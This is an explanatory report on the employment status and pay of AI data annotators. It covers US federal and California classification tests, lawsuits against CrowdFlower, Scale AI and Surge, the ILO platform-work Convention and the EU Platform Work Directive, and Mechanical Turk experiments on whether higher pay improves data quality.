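The two core factors in the Department of Labor's test are how much control the company has over the work, and whether the worker has an opportunity for profit or loss through initiative or investment. *The DOL Just Flipped Its Contractor Test Back* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, explains that when both factors point to the same answer, the department considers it very likely to be right. When they point to different answers, three other factors help to decide: the skill required, how permanent the relationship is, and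 whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production. What people do in practice counts for more than what their contract would allow.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, welcomed the change as "reality-based clarity" for companies and contractors. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger labour protections, had called the February proposal a weaker standard, and its *Department of Labor proposes new rule* warns that the proposal would make misclassification easier.

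Both could be right. A test that depends mainly on two factors has more predictable results than one that weighs six equally. But the 2024 rule gave full weight to whether the work was integral to the company's business, and this is one of annotators' best arguments, because a company that sells labelled data needs people to label it. The new rule narrows this factor and makes it secondary.

Judges follow their own precedents and do not have to adopt the department's view, so the change will probably affect federal investigations more than private lawsuits. It does not change state law, including California's.

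### California's ABC test

California presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut this, the company must prove three things, known as A, B and C:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** the worker has an independent trade or business doing the same kind of work.

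The worker is an employee unless the company proves every condition of the test. This test is much harder for companies to meet than the federal one, in which no single factor is decisive and the worker normally has to prove employment. California voters exempted many app-based drivers in 2020, but that exemption does not cover annotators.

### Applying the tests to two workers

One hypothetical worker in California spent an afternoon on Mechanical Turk, tagging photographs and transcribing receipts for six requesters, while another spent two months comparing chatbot answers on a managed platform such as Outlier.

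| Question | Marketplace worker | Managed-platform worker |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the work? (federal test, part A) | Mostly the worker, who picks the tasks, though requesters can reject them | Shared: the worker chooses the hours, while the platform assigns and times the tasks |
| Can initiative raise earnings? (federal test) | To some extent, by finding better requesters | Very little, beyond working longer or faster |
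| How long does the relationship last? (federal test) | Often minutes with each requester | Often weeks or months with one company |
| Is the work part of the company's business? (federal test, part B) | It depends on the requester | Yes, the platform sells annotation |
| Does the worker have a separate business? (part C) | Rarely | Rarely, except for some specialists |

Under the federal test, the marketplace worker has a weak claim to employee status. Nobody supervised the work, and the worker could walk away from any requester. Finding good requesters also took skill and raised earnings, as Benson and colleagues' experiment showed. A platform's lawyer could argue that this shows initiative. The worker could answer that choosing between fixed prices is not running a business, but the control factor would still point towards contractor status.

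Workers on managed platforms have a better chance of being classified as employees. Under the 2021 rule, people who could raise their earnings only by working longer or faster did not have the opportunity for profit that marks a contractor, and the new rule is substantially similar. The control factor is less clear. Outlier requires no minimum hours and lets workers decline projects, which suggests contractor status, but time limits and assigned projects suggest employment. If the two core factors point in different directions, the platform's dependence on annotation would support employee status, while an irregular supply of tasks or the specialist skill of a doctor or lawyer would support contractor status.

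The difference between platforms is clearer under California's test. Part B alone may make workers on managed platforms employees, because a company that sells labelled data can hardly argue that labelling is outside its usual business.

The marketplace worker would probably also win on part C, since few people on Mechanical Turk had an annotation business of their own. But the worker would first have to show whose employee they were. An insurer that bought 50 cents' worth of receipt transcription could say that it was a customer and that transcription was not its business. Amazon could point out that it describes the site as a mere venue.

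Courts do not always accept a platform's claim that it is only a venue. In 2015 a federal judge in California rejected Uber's argument that it was a technology company and not in the transport business. But Uber set the fares, whereas requesters on Mechanical Turk set the rewards and decided whether to pay them. This gave Amazon a good argument that it was only a venue, though the argument could be challenged because Amazon controlled accounts, approval rates and payouts.

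Workers also had little opportunity to challenge their classification. They had agreed to take disputes with Amazon to individual arbitration, or to a small claims court if the claim qualified, and not to join class actions. An American who earned $5 an hour for ten hours a week fell $1,170 a year short of the federal minimum wage. That is a lot for the worker, but few lawyers would bring a case against Amazon over that amount unless they could combine many such claims.

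### Two early cases

The first important American case was *Otey v. CrowdFlower*, which a worker filed in federal court in California in 2012. CrowdFlower, which now belongs to Appen, divided its clients' jobs into microtasks and distributed them through Mechanical Turk and other sites. Christopher Otey argued that he and others were employees and that CrowdFlower paid them about $2 or $3 an hour, far less than the minimum wage. Some people who did its tasks received points or game credits instead of money, so the rule that wages must be paid in cash might have mattered too.

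CrowdFlower agreed to pay about $585,000 in a settlement and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the settlement in 2015 without deciding whether crowd workers were employees, so workers who later sued other platforms had no ruling from the case to cite.

Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on a crowd worker's employment status on 1 December 2020. The worker photographed product displays in shops and petrol stations for a platform, completing nearly 3,000 jobs in 11 months. He did not have to accept any of them, and the lower courts had decided that he was not an employee.

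The Federal Labour Court disagreed because of how the platform organised the work. The worker had to do the simple jobs himself and follow detailed instructions. Completing more jobs raised his level on the app, and higher levels let him accept several at once and combine them in one trip, which was the only way he could earn a worthwhile hourly wage. The court concluded that the platform used these incentives to keep him working continuously, much as an employer would, although he was free to refuse any job.

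The same reasoning could apply to annotation platforms that give more or better tasks to people with high ratings. Mechanical Turk's approval rates worked somewhat like this, but workers there dealt with many requesters. The German platform issued the instructions and ran the level system itself, so the ruling is more useful to workers on managed platforms. A German court would still have to examine how much the individual worker depended on the platform.

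The court ruled that the man was an employee, but it also held that the platform had validly ended his employment by giving notice. It said he could not assume that his pay as an employee would match what he had earned per job, and it sent the question of pay back to a lower court.

### The Scale AI settlement

The largest known dispute over annotators' status is *McKinney v. Scale AI*. Steve McKinney, a former worker, filed it in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024 against Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives, including Scale's then chief executive, Alexandr Wang. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* reports that Outlier allegedly attracted people by offering $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused their pay when a project went over its time limit. McKinney also complained that compulsory training was unpaid, and said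 workers had no control over their tasks, rates or deadlines.

King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* adds that software allegedly took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. These details were useful under part A because they suggested Scale controlled how people worked. Clarkson Law Firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers*, which announces a suit in the same court on behalf of an unnamed worker, alleges that the software monitored "every keystroke".

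More suits followed within weeks. In January 2025, a woman who had worked for Outlier the previous spring said she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for five. Another group of contractors sued over psychological harm from violent and abusive material.

Scale denied the claims. A spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that feedback from workers was "overwhelmingly positive" and that the company worked hard to pay them fairly (*Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*).

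The two sides in McKinney's case settled before trial, with a retired judge as mediator. According to King & Siegel, Scale will pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement covers everyone who worked as a contributor for Scale or its affiliate Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026.

The court has given preliminary approval. Normally, the parties can then notify the workers, who can object or opt out before the judge makes a final decision. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported final approval.

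The payments may be modest. McKinney's side originally estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 workers in California were affected. If the fund were divided equally among them, each would get $625 to $1,250 before lawyers' fees and other costs. In the earlier example, where the platform owed the worker $80 a day, that would cover roughly 8 to 16 days. The actual amounts will depend on the size of the final class and how the fund is divided.

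Early estimates put the damages at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the damages were $200 million, the fund would cover about 6% of them, though McKinney might have won less at trial, or nothing.

King & Siegel, which represents workers in cases like this, takes the settlement as a sign that Scale would have struggled to satisfy parts A and B. That seems plausible, particularly for B. But $12.5 million is less than a thousandth of the $14 billion Meta invested in Scale, and a company can reasonably pay that much to avoid a long trial it expects to win. As with CrowdFlower, the settlement left open whether the workers were employees.

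King & Siegel also mention no promise by Scale to change how it classifies people. WorkWhile, an app that supplies businesses with temporary workers, did make such a promise after the city of San Francisco sued it. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Chiu secures $1 million settlement for workers misclassified by WorkWhile* describes people who often did the same jobs as a client's employees but had no right to overtime or paid sick leave. WorkWhile settled the case in October 2026 by agreeing to treat all its California workers as employees, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*. The case is only a rough guide to annotation because WorkWhile's workers filled shifts in warehouses and kitchens, but the settlement changed workers' status, which a cash payment alone does not do.

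### Other suits and a dropped investigation

Surge AI faces similar accusations. In May 2025, Clarkson filed a proposed class action in San Francisco on behalf of a worker on DataAnnotation, Surge's platform. The complaint alleges that Surge misclassified its annotators and did not pay them for training. Part B could be as hard for Surge to satisfy as for Scale, since both companies sell human data to AI developers.

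Mercor also has some of the features that helped McKinney's case. It reviews screenshots, deducts hours and sets weekly caps. But many of its recruits have professional training, and a lawyer with a practice and several clients might really run an independent business. Mercor could therefore have a stronger case for treating some workers as contractors than others.

Chloe Agape's suit against Scale suggests that a worker's classification can have little to do with the work. Gazetteer SF reports that Scale hired her as a contractor in November 2023, made her an hourly employee the following March and gave her a salaried role in June. She says she did similar work in all three positions. She also alleges that she went without meal and rest breaks while she was an employee, and that the company discouraged her from recording overtime. If that is true, she still had to enforce the rights she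 gained as an employee.

Agape filed her complaint on 9 May 2025, the day news broke that the Department of Labor had ended its investigation into Scale. The department had spent nearly a year examining whether Scale complied with the FLSA, and Gazetteer SF reports that it was also looking at HireArt and the freelancing site Upwork. Reuters' *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* (2025) quotes Scale as "pleased with the update" but gives no reason for the closure.

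Eight days earlier, the department had told its investigators to stop using the 2024 rule. The department may have dropped the case because the new government took a more lenient approach, or because investigators found too little evidence. Closing an investigation does not clear the company or stop workers from suing.

### The case for contractor status

Platforms argue that annotators are independent because they decide whether, when and how much to work. An annotator can do tasks for an hour one evening, then ignore the platform for a month and work for a competitor, which few employers would allow.

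Supporters of the federal rule see these choices as a form of enterprise. In *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App Based Contractor Work*, Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026) stress that a platform worker's initiative and discretion can create business opportunities. They add that a platform's contractual rights may matter little if it never uses them. This argument can also help workers, since Holecek and colleagues accept that the freedom to negotiate rates or work for competitors means less when workers cannot use it in practice. For example, an annotator who is allowed to decline a project but gets no work for three weeks after doing so has less freedom than the contract suggests.

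Gayed cites a 2023 government survey in which 80.3% of Americans whose main job was contract work preferred it to a traditional job. The survey included consultants, builders and others who set their own prices, so it is weak evidence about annotators in particular. It also excluded people who do tasks as a sideline, and they may value flexibility even more.

An employer can let employees choose their own hours, so flexibility does not legally require contractor status. Cost is a bigger obstacle to hiring annotators as employees. A platform that had to pay for every hour would lose money on someone who read instructions for three hours and then did one task. It would probably accept fewer people, test them more carefully and limit when they could log in. Workers with steady hours would gain, while some who wanted only an occasional hour might lose the work.

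Employee status does not guarantee good pay. In the 2025 union survey, part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour and contractors $20.50. The extra payroll tax that contractors pay would take about $1.60 of the difference. Contractors may have done more specialised work, and the figures leave out unpaid time, but the gap is one reason some annotators might hesitate to become employees.

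### Workers in other countries

Most of the world's annotators can gain very little from these American cases. A worker in Oakland and a worker in Nairobi might do the same kind of task for Scale on the same day, but only the one in Oakland could claim a share of the McKinney settlement.

The worker in Nairobi would normally have to rely on Kenyan law, but the company might have no office in Kenya, and the contract might require arbitration under foreign law. Amazon's agreement required arbitration under the law of Washington State. Workers could take part by telephone or in writing, so they did not have to travel, but they still faced the difficulty of arguing a case under unfamiliar law over a small sum.

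Local courts sometimes accept jurisdiction over a foreign client. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal decided that former content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although a local contractor had hired them. The contractor had an office and formal employees in Nairobi, so the moderators had clearer evidence of where and for whom they worked than someone doing microtasks at home would have.

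A platform can also respond to rules in one place by moving work to another. If California made an hour of annotation cost $25, a client that only needed photographs tagged could buy that hour elsewhere for a few dollars. This is less likely for tasks that need an American lawyer or a native speaker of a particular language. The European Union's presumption of employment for platform workers and the International Labour Organization's Convention 193 extend the debate beyond the United States. But a worker still needs a government or court that can enforce a decision against the company that pays them.

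## What do the newest international rules require of platforms?

Two recent sets of rules deal directly with platform work. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention 193, a treaty that any of its member countries can join. The European Union passed a law, Directive 2024/2831, in October 2024 and gave its 27 members until 2 December 2026 to put it into effect. Both are addressed to governments, which must then make platforms comply. Mechanical Turk closed two months before the European deadline, but its practices of paying in gift cards, rejecting work and freezing accounts are still useful for testing what the new rules would change.

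### What Convention 193 requires on pay

The ILO's members adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, online or in a particular place. This definition fits most annotation sites, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026 for digital* lists data work among the kinds of work the treaty addresses. The treaty's definition of a worker includes contractors.

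Article 9 requires governments to ensure that workers have the correct employment status, "guided mainly by the facts" about the work and the pay. A contract that calls someone a contractor does not alone determine that person's status. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the wording also lets countries presume that platform workers are employees. De Stefano, a labour-law professor in Toronto, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and his readings tend to favour workers.

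Some of the other duties depend on the worker's status:

| What the Convention requires | Employees | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Timely and full payment of money due (Article 10) | Yes | Yes |
| At least the minimum wage, if the country has one (Article 10) | Yes | Governments must only consider it |
| Repayment of expenses, according to national law (Article 10) | Yes | Not required |
| Clear information on pay and deductions (Article 11) | Yes | Yes |
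| Explanation and review of automated decisions (Article 15) | Yes | Yes, but governments may take status into account |
| No suspension on discriminatory or unlawful grounds (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |

The minimum wage is the biggest difference. Under Article 10, a government could consider extending the minimum wage to contractors, decide against it, and still comply. An article in the National Law Review tells American companies that the minimum wage applies whatever a worker's formal status, but Article 10 does not require this.

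An annotator who earns $4 an hour in a country with a $7 minimum wage would be owed another $3 an hour as an employee, but as a contractor would be entitled only to receive the $4 on time and in full. Contractors would not necessarily be owed anything for time the contract doesn't pay for, such as training, because the Convention protects only money due under the law, a collective agreement or the contract.

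Article 11 would help workers check their pay afterwards, for example when a platform has deducted some of their hours. It is less clear whether platforms would also have to estimate a task's duration before it starts.

Under Article 15, workers can ask for a written explanation when an automated system generates a significant decision that harms their access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if the system withholds money due to them or suspends their account. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to reverse the decision, since running the same software on the same data would not be a real review. This reading is sensible, but a government could choose a weaker one.

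The negotiating record may not settle such questions. According to De Stefano, the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated Article 15 behind closed doors, along with the provisions on contractors' minimum pay, suspension and governing law. Platforms may also point to Article 24, which requires governments to protect commercially sensitive information. De Stefano argues they cannot use it as a blanket excuse for withholding information workers need.

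The Convention could also help annotators who come across distressing material. Article 5 lets workers leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an "imminent and serious danger" to their health, without "undue consequences". De Stefano applies this to online workers exposed to harmful content. An annotator who abandoned a task because of images of suicide could argue that losing pay for time already spent was an undue consequence, though it might be hard to prove that the danger was imminent and serious.

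### Exclusions and ratification

Article 2 lets a country exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if applying the rules to them raises "special problems of a substantial nature". The government must first consult employers' and workers' organisations. It must also give the ILO its reasons and, where practicable, gradually extend the rules to the excluded group. The Convention does not define "special problems". A government might exclude some of the lowest-paid platform workers by arguing that it cannot supervise foreign microtask sites.

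The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers the second ratification. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) was still urging governments to do so.

### The European presumption of employment

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. A worker first points to facts that indicate direction and control, such as assigned tasks and strict time limits. The court then presumes the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. California's test favours workers more because it presumes employment from the start.

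Each EU country still uses its own definition of employment, so the same annotator could be an employee in one and a contractor in another. The final Platform Work Directive requires each country to create its own presumption of employment. Earlier drafts would have created a single presumption for the whole EU, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025). The national presumptions cover only work from 2 December 2026 onwards, and countries do not have to apply them in tax, criminal or social security cases.

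An annotator who becomes an employee gains whatever minimum wage and other rights national law provides. The Directive does not set a rate of pay.

### European rules on automated management

The Directive's rules on automated management also protect contractors. Platforms must tell workers what their software monitors, the main factors in its decisions and the grounds for refusing payment. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

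These rules are stricter than the Convention's, which set no fixed deadlines and do not require a human to make the original decision to suspend someone. The Directive also covers decisions that software only "supports". It makes an exception for "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, but that regulation concerns people who sell to consumers, so annotators working for companies should usually keep their right to an explanation and review.

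The European Union almost certainly meant the Directive to cover annotation. The preamble describes microwork platforms as a type of digital labour platform and gives tagging as an example of their tasks. The law excludes sites that only display job advertisements, but Mechanical Turk did much more than that.

Workers hired through another company must have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. This could help people who do tasks on Microsoft's UHRS but receive their pay from Clickworker, because neither company could avoid its duties by claiming that the other was responsible.

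Workers can also take their ratings and reviews to another platform. Someone with 210,000 approved tasks on a site that was closing could ask the site to send that record directly to a competitor, although the competitor would not have to take it into account.

The Directive may also produce better evidence on pay at managed platforms. Authorities and workers' representatives can ask a platform for the average income and weekly hours of its regular workers in their country. But platforms do not have to publish the data, and averages can hide many people who earn very little.

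### Which countries met the deadline?

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026, according to a count by the news site EUobserver. Unions fear that other countries will weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the Directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws giving platform workers employment status.

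Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three countries because they left out Lithuania. They found eight that had not even published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that Germany's upper house of parliament had recently urged the government to produce one.

The delay matters because workers normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. An annotator in Slovakia can already use the new rights, while one in Germany still has to rely mainly on older law. German judges should interpret that law in line with the Directive where they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries, but workers do not receive the money. In 2025, it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers.

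### What employers and unions want

Lawyers who advise employers have focused on cost and uncertainty. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, ask how each country will implement the Directive. This concern is reasonable, because a platform with workers in all 27 countries may face 27 versions of the presumption. The law firm Garrigues, in *Mexico ILO adopts historic convention regulate work digital platforms and requires review*, expects the Convention to pose "significant challenges" for platforms and for companies that buy services through them.

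Unions are trying to stop governments from weakening the Directive. In March 2026 the European Trade Union Confederation published a guide, ETUC (2026), that lists warning signs to look for in national laws. The guide also includes a recruitment text for people who think they "might be bogus self-employed". Under the Directive, countries may not use it as a reason to reduce existing protection, but a government could give another reason.

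RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and similar organisations, calls the Convention "an essential floor of rights" but considers the platforms' business model extractive. De Stefano accepts that some provisions are weaker than they should be, but still regards the Convention as a major advance because it gives contractors protections that international labour standards had rarely offered them.

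### Payment in gift-card credit

The Convention comes close to prohibiting gift-card pay but does not mention it. Article 10 requires "lawful means of payment" for contractors as well as employees, and lets each country decide what is lawful. The ILO's 1949 convention on wages explicitly bans payment in vouchers or coupons, but it protects only wage earners.

Under the Convention, whether a contractor paid in store credit had been paid in full would depend on national law. If a contractor agreed to receive $100 in store credit and received it, the platform could argue that it had paid in full. The contractor could reply that the credit was worth only $80 in cash.

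The Directive has no rule on the means of payment. A worker whom a court classifies as an employee could use national wage laws, which may require payment in money. A contractor might at least be able to demand an explanation. On Mechanical Turk, some workers abroad waited years to become "eligible" for bank transfers without learning which requirement they had not met. If software made or supported that decision, a similar platform would now have to explain it to a worker in Slovakia, but it could still pay that worker in gift cards.

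### A client's unexplained rejection

The Convention gives workers little protection when a client rejects an answer by hand, because Article 15 covers only decisions that an automated system generates. Article 10 protects money that is due, but under a contract like Mechanical Turk's, workers are owed nothing for rejected work. A worker would have a better case if a managed platform's own software scored the answer and withheld the pay.

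The Directive is more promising, but its wording is ambiguous. Article 11 requires written reasons for "any decision to refuse the payment for work performed", which could be read to include a refusal by a human client. But the phrase appears in a list that begins with automated decisions, in a chapter on automated management, so a platform could argue that it covers only refusals in which software played a part. The worker could answer that software did play a part if it automatically cancelled the payment when the client clicked "reject".

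AI Insights, a client on Mechanical Turk, rejected 131 one-cent tasks, worth $1.31 in total. If a worker in Slovakia lost pay this way and the Directive applied, the platform would have to give reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. Amazon's refusal to get involved would hardly count as the "adequately substantiated" reply the Directive requires, so Amazon would probably have to get an explanation from the client.

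The worker might also challenge the effect on their approval rate. Only a human may decide to restrict an account, and the preamble defines restriction to include limiting access to assignments. A platform may break this rule if its software automatically offers less work to people with low ratings. The argument is weaker when each client sets its own minimum rating, since the client could then claim it was only choosing whom to hire.

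### A frozen balance

Workers with frozen balances have the strongest case under both sets of rules. If software withholds money that is due or suspends an account, the Convention lets the worker ask for a review with human involvement. Article 17 also forbids suspension on "unlawful grounds". De Stefano thinks this could include arbitrary or groundless suspensions, even of contractors. However, a platform might claim that no money is due because its terms let it keep the balance of anyone it suspects of cheating. The worker would then have to show that the terms were unlawful.

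If a platform suspends a Slovak worker on 1 March 2027, the Directive requires that a person make the decision and that the platform give the worker written reasons that day. If the worker asks for a review on 5 March, the platform must reply by 19 March.

The deadline for correcting a mistake is less clear. A platform that has infringed the worker's rights must correct the infringement within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". If "the decision" means the original suspension, the deadline is 15 March, four days before the platform has to answer the worker. The two weeks may instead run from the review.

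If the platform cannot undo the decision, it must offer "adequate compensation". A European court would probably expect much more than the $10 gift card that Amazon gave the mother who lost two weeks of work to a mistaken suspension. Prolific already releases the undisputed part of a balance while it investigates, but the Directive does not require platforms to do this.

Regulators can fine platforms that break the rules on automated decisions up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same limit as under EU data protection law. They have already acted against automated suspensions under existing law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers.

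### Can a worker abroad enforce the rules?

The Directive covers workers in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It covers someone in Bratislava who works for an American company, even if the contract chooses American law. It does not cover someone in Cairo who works for Clickworker, a German company. Unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest can bring a case on a worker's behalf, which could make it practical to pursue a small sum.

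The Convention could eventually cover that worker if Egypt ratified it and passed suitable laws. But Article 24 requires a country to apply the rules to platforms "operating" in its territory, and it is unclear whether that includes a website with no office or staff there. The ILO examines what governments do and has no court where a worker can sue a platform.

Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the worker's terms. The article also allows exceptions and tells governments to take "the contractual arrangements" into account. A platform could argue that this supports a clause like Amazon's, which chose Washington State law. De Stefano disagrees, because Article 21 promises workers "easy access" to dispute resolution and remedies, and few people could afford to pursue a small claim under foreign law.

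His reading would be much more useful to annotators, but national lawmakers and judges would have to adopt it. A worker who won in a Cairo court might still need a German or American court to make the company pay. For a balance of $30, the worker would probably give up unless a union or regulator took on the case.

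## Does higher pay produce better data?

Since at least 2009, researchers have tested whether higher pay improves data by offering people on Mechanical Turk different amounts for the same task and comparing the results. Higher pay often made little difference to accuracy, but it did help on some tasks. The differences between these tasks give a fairly good idea of when paying more can improve the work.

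### More work, but no better

The best-known result comes from two experiments in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009). Workers put images in order and found words in a jumble of letters. Those offered more money did more work but were no more accurate.

Mason and Watts explained this by anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees. When they asked workers afterwards what the task should have paid, workers named more than they had received, and better-paid workers named higher figures. A worker who gets 2 cents per task might think 4 would be fair, while one who gets 10 might think 12 would be. The second earns five times as much, but both would feel slightly underpaid, so neither would have more reason than the other to take extra care.

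If workers judge pay this way, they should react more to a change in pay than to its level. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found this with bonuses for good work of 4 to 32 cents on top of a one-cent payment. The size of the bonus alone affected neither effort nor quality. But when workers did two tasks of the same type in a row, quality rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. If this also applies to longer jobs, the contractors whom Mercor moved from $21 an hour to $16 might have worked less carefully than newcomers who started at $16.

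How requesters structured pay also mattered. Mason and Watts compared a piece rate, which pays for each item, with a quota, which pays only for completing a set amount. The quota produced better work for less pay, perhaps partly because a worker on a piece rate can skip the hard items and still earn something from the easy ones.

Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, studied workers in the United States and India. Litman writes in *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, a post on CloudResearch's website, that pay did not change the reliability of survey answers in either country. A 2017 review, *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, says only that pay did not "generally" affect it. The review also lists Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) among those who found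 that money did not improve accuracy.

Reliability here means that a person answers similar questions in similar ways. It differs from accuracy, since someone can misunderstand an instruction consistently. Litman also looked at 30 studies on the site and found that when pay was low, workers returned more tasks unfinished and spent less time on each question. Low pay may therefore have done some harm that the reliability scores did not reflect.

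### A task where more money helped

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found a task on which higher pay did improve accuracy. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and offered workers 50 cents to find them. A thousand people took part. After accepting the task, some learned that they would get an extra dollar however they performed, and others that they would get it only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. The rest heard nothing about a bonus.

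Workers in both bonus groups found an average of 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes than those without a bonus. The gain is modest and the statistical evidence for it is not especially strong, but later experiments in the same paper support it. Paying the $1 bonus unconditionally brought the cost to $1.50 per worker. The accuracy bonus produced about the same gain for 97 cents per worker, because only about 47% of the workers who tried for it earned it.

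The bonus had to be large enough to notice. An offer of 5 cents made little or no difference. Across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues think this explains why some earlier experiments found no effect, since one of them offered a bonus of only 3 cents on a 30-cent task. Other studies, including the one by Rogstadius and colleagues, may have used tasks so easy that people did them well even for low pay.

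The wording of the target mattered too. Some workers had to find at least five mistakes to get the bonus, and others had to find 25% of the mistakes found by other workers. With 20 mistakes in the article, these targets were practically the same, but the 25% group found 1.9 more mistakes on average. These workers did not know how many mistakes there were, so they may have kept looking to be safe. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

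Ho and colleagues then asked workers whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. They invited 800 people, and this time most knew the full pay before they accepted. Workers offered $1.50 gave more correct answers than those offered 50 cents, and those offered 50 cents plus a $1 accuracy bonus did best. Another group accepted the task for 50 cents and then learned they would get an extra dollar. They did no better than those who knew about the $1.50 from the start, so the improvement did not come from gratitude for a surprise.

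### Transcription bonuses that did not work

Accuracy bonuses did not clearly improve results on two tasks that are closer to ordinary annotation. In one, 220 workers transcribed handwriting. Those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room to improve. On the harder of the two passages, accuracy was 92.3% without a bonus and 93.5% with one, a difference that could have been due to chance.

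The other task was to transcribe ten short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Ho and colleagues offered a dollar for reaching 80%, 85% or 90%, but none of the three offers improved accuracy. The 400 workers were probably already writing down what they could hear, and a bonus could not help them understand an unfamiliar accent.

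The four tasks differ in whether effort improves the answer. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in comparing images. In the two transcription tasks, people who took longer were no more accurate. These are only correlations, since careful people may simply work more slowly, but the pattern matches the bonus results.

Although the transcription experiments tested bonuses rather than higher basic pay, it would be surprising if an unconditional raise had improved accuracy when a reward for accuracy did not. Ho and colleagues call audio transcription one of the most common tasks on Mechanical Turk, so many requesters may have had little accuracy to gain by paying more.

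### What happens when payment is certain

Ho and colleagues also promised half of the proofreaders the basic 50 cents if they found at least one mistake. Among workers not offered a bonus, those who received this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who didn't. Any requester on Mechanical Turk could reject poor work, so workers may have treated ordinary pay as if it depended on quality.

The paper sets this out as a formula. A worker weighs the money they expect against the effort, and careful work is worthwhile when:

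p × (rise in chance of basic pay) + b × (rise in chance of bonus) > cost of the extra effort

Here p is the basic pay and b is the accuracy bonus. Suppose a worker believes that a quick read has an 80% chance of approval and a careful one 95%, and wants at least 12 cents for the extra effort. A careful read also raises the chance of earning the bonus from 10% to 50%.

| Offer | Expected gain from reading carefully | Worth 12 cents of effort? |
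|---|---|---|
| 50 cents, with a risk of rejection | 7.5 cents | No |
| $1.50, with a risk of rejection | 22.5 cents | Yes |
| $1.50, guaranteed | Nothing | No |
| 50 cents with a risk of rejection, plus a $1 accuracy bonus | 47.5 cents | Yes |

This explains how higher pay can improve work even without a bonus, because the worker has more to lose from a rejection. It also explains why a bonus does more than a raise of the same size. But the risk of rejection gives workers a reason to be careful only if it depends on the quality of their work. If a requester rejects everything, as AI Insights did, or rejects at random, careful workers are no more likely to get paid than careless ones.

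The formula does not fit all of the results. It implies that raising a guaranteed payment has no effect, since the worker gets the money anyway. But the proofreaders with guaranteed pay found about 1.5 more mistakes when they also got the unconditional dollar. Some may not have believed the guarantee, and others may have worked harder for someone who paid them decently.

The guarantee was also unusual. The researchers promised to pay anyone who found one mistake, which may have suggested that one was enough. A promise to pay for any honest attempt would protect workers from unfair rejection without setting such a low standard, and might reduce accuracy less.

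### Does it matter whether the pay feels fair?

Ye, You and Robert's *When Does More Money Work?* (2017) suggested that higher pay improves work when it makes people feel fairly treated. They offered 152 American workers either 40 cents or $1 for a task of about eight minutes. The workers clicked a moving button as often as they could for two minutes, and read instructions telling them to ignore a question and click the title instead. Afterwards they rated the fairness of the pay on a five-point scale.

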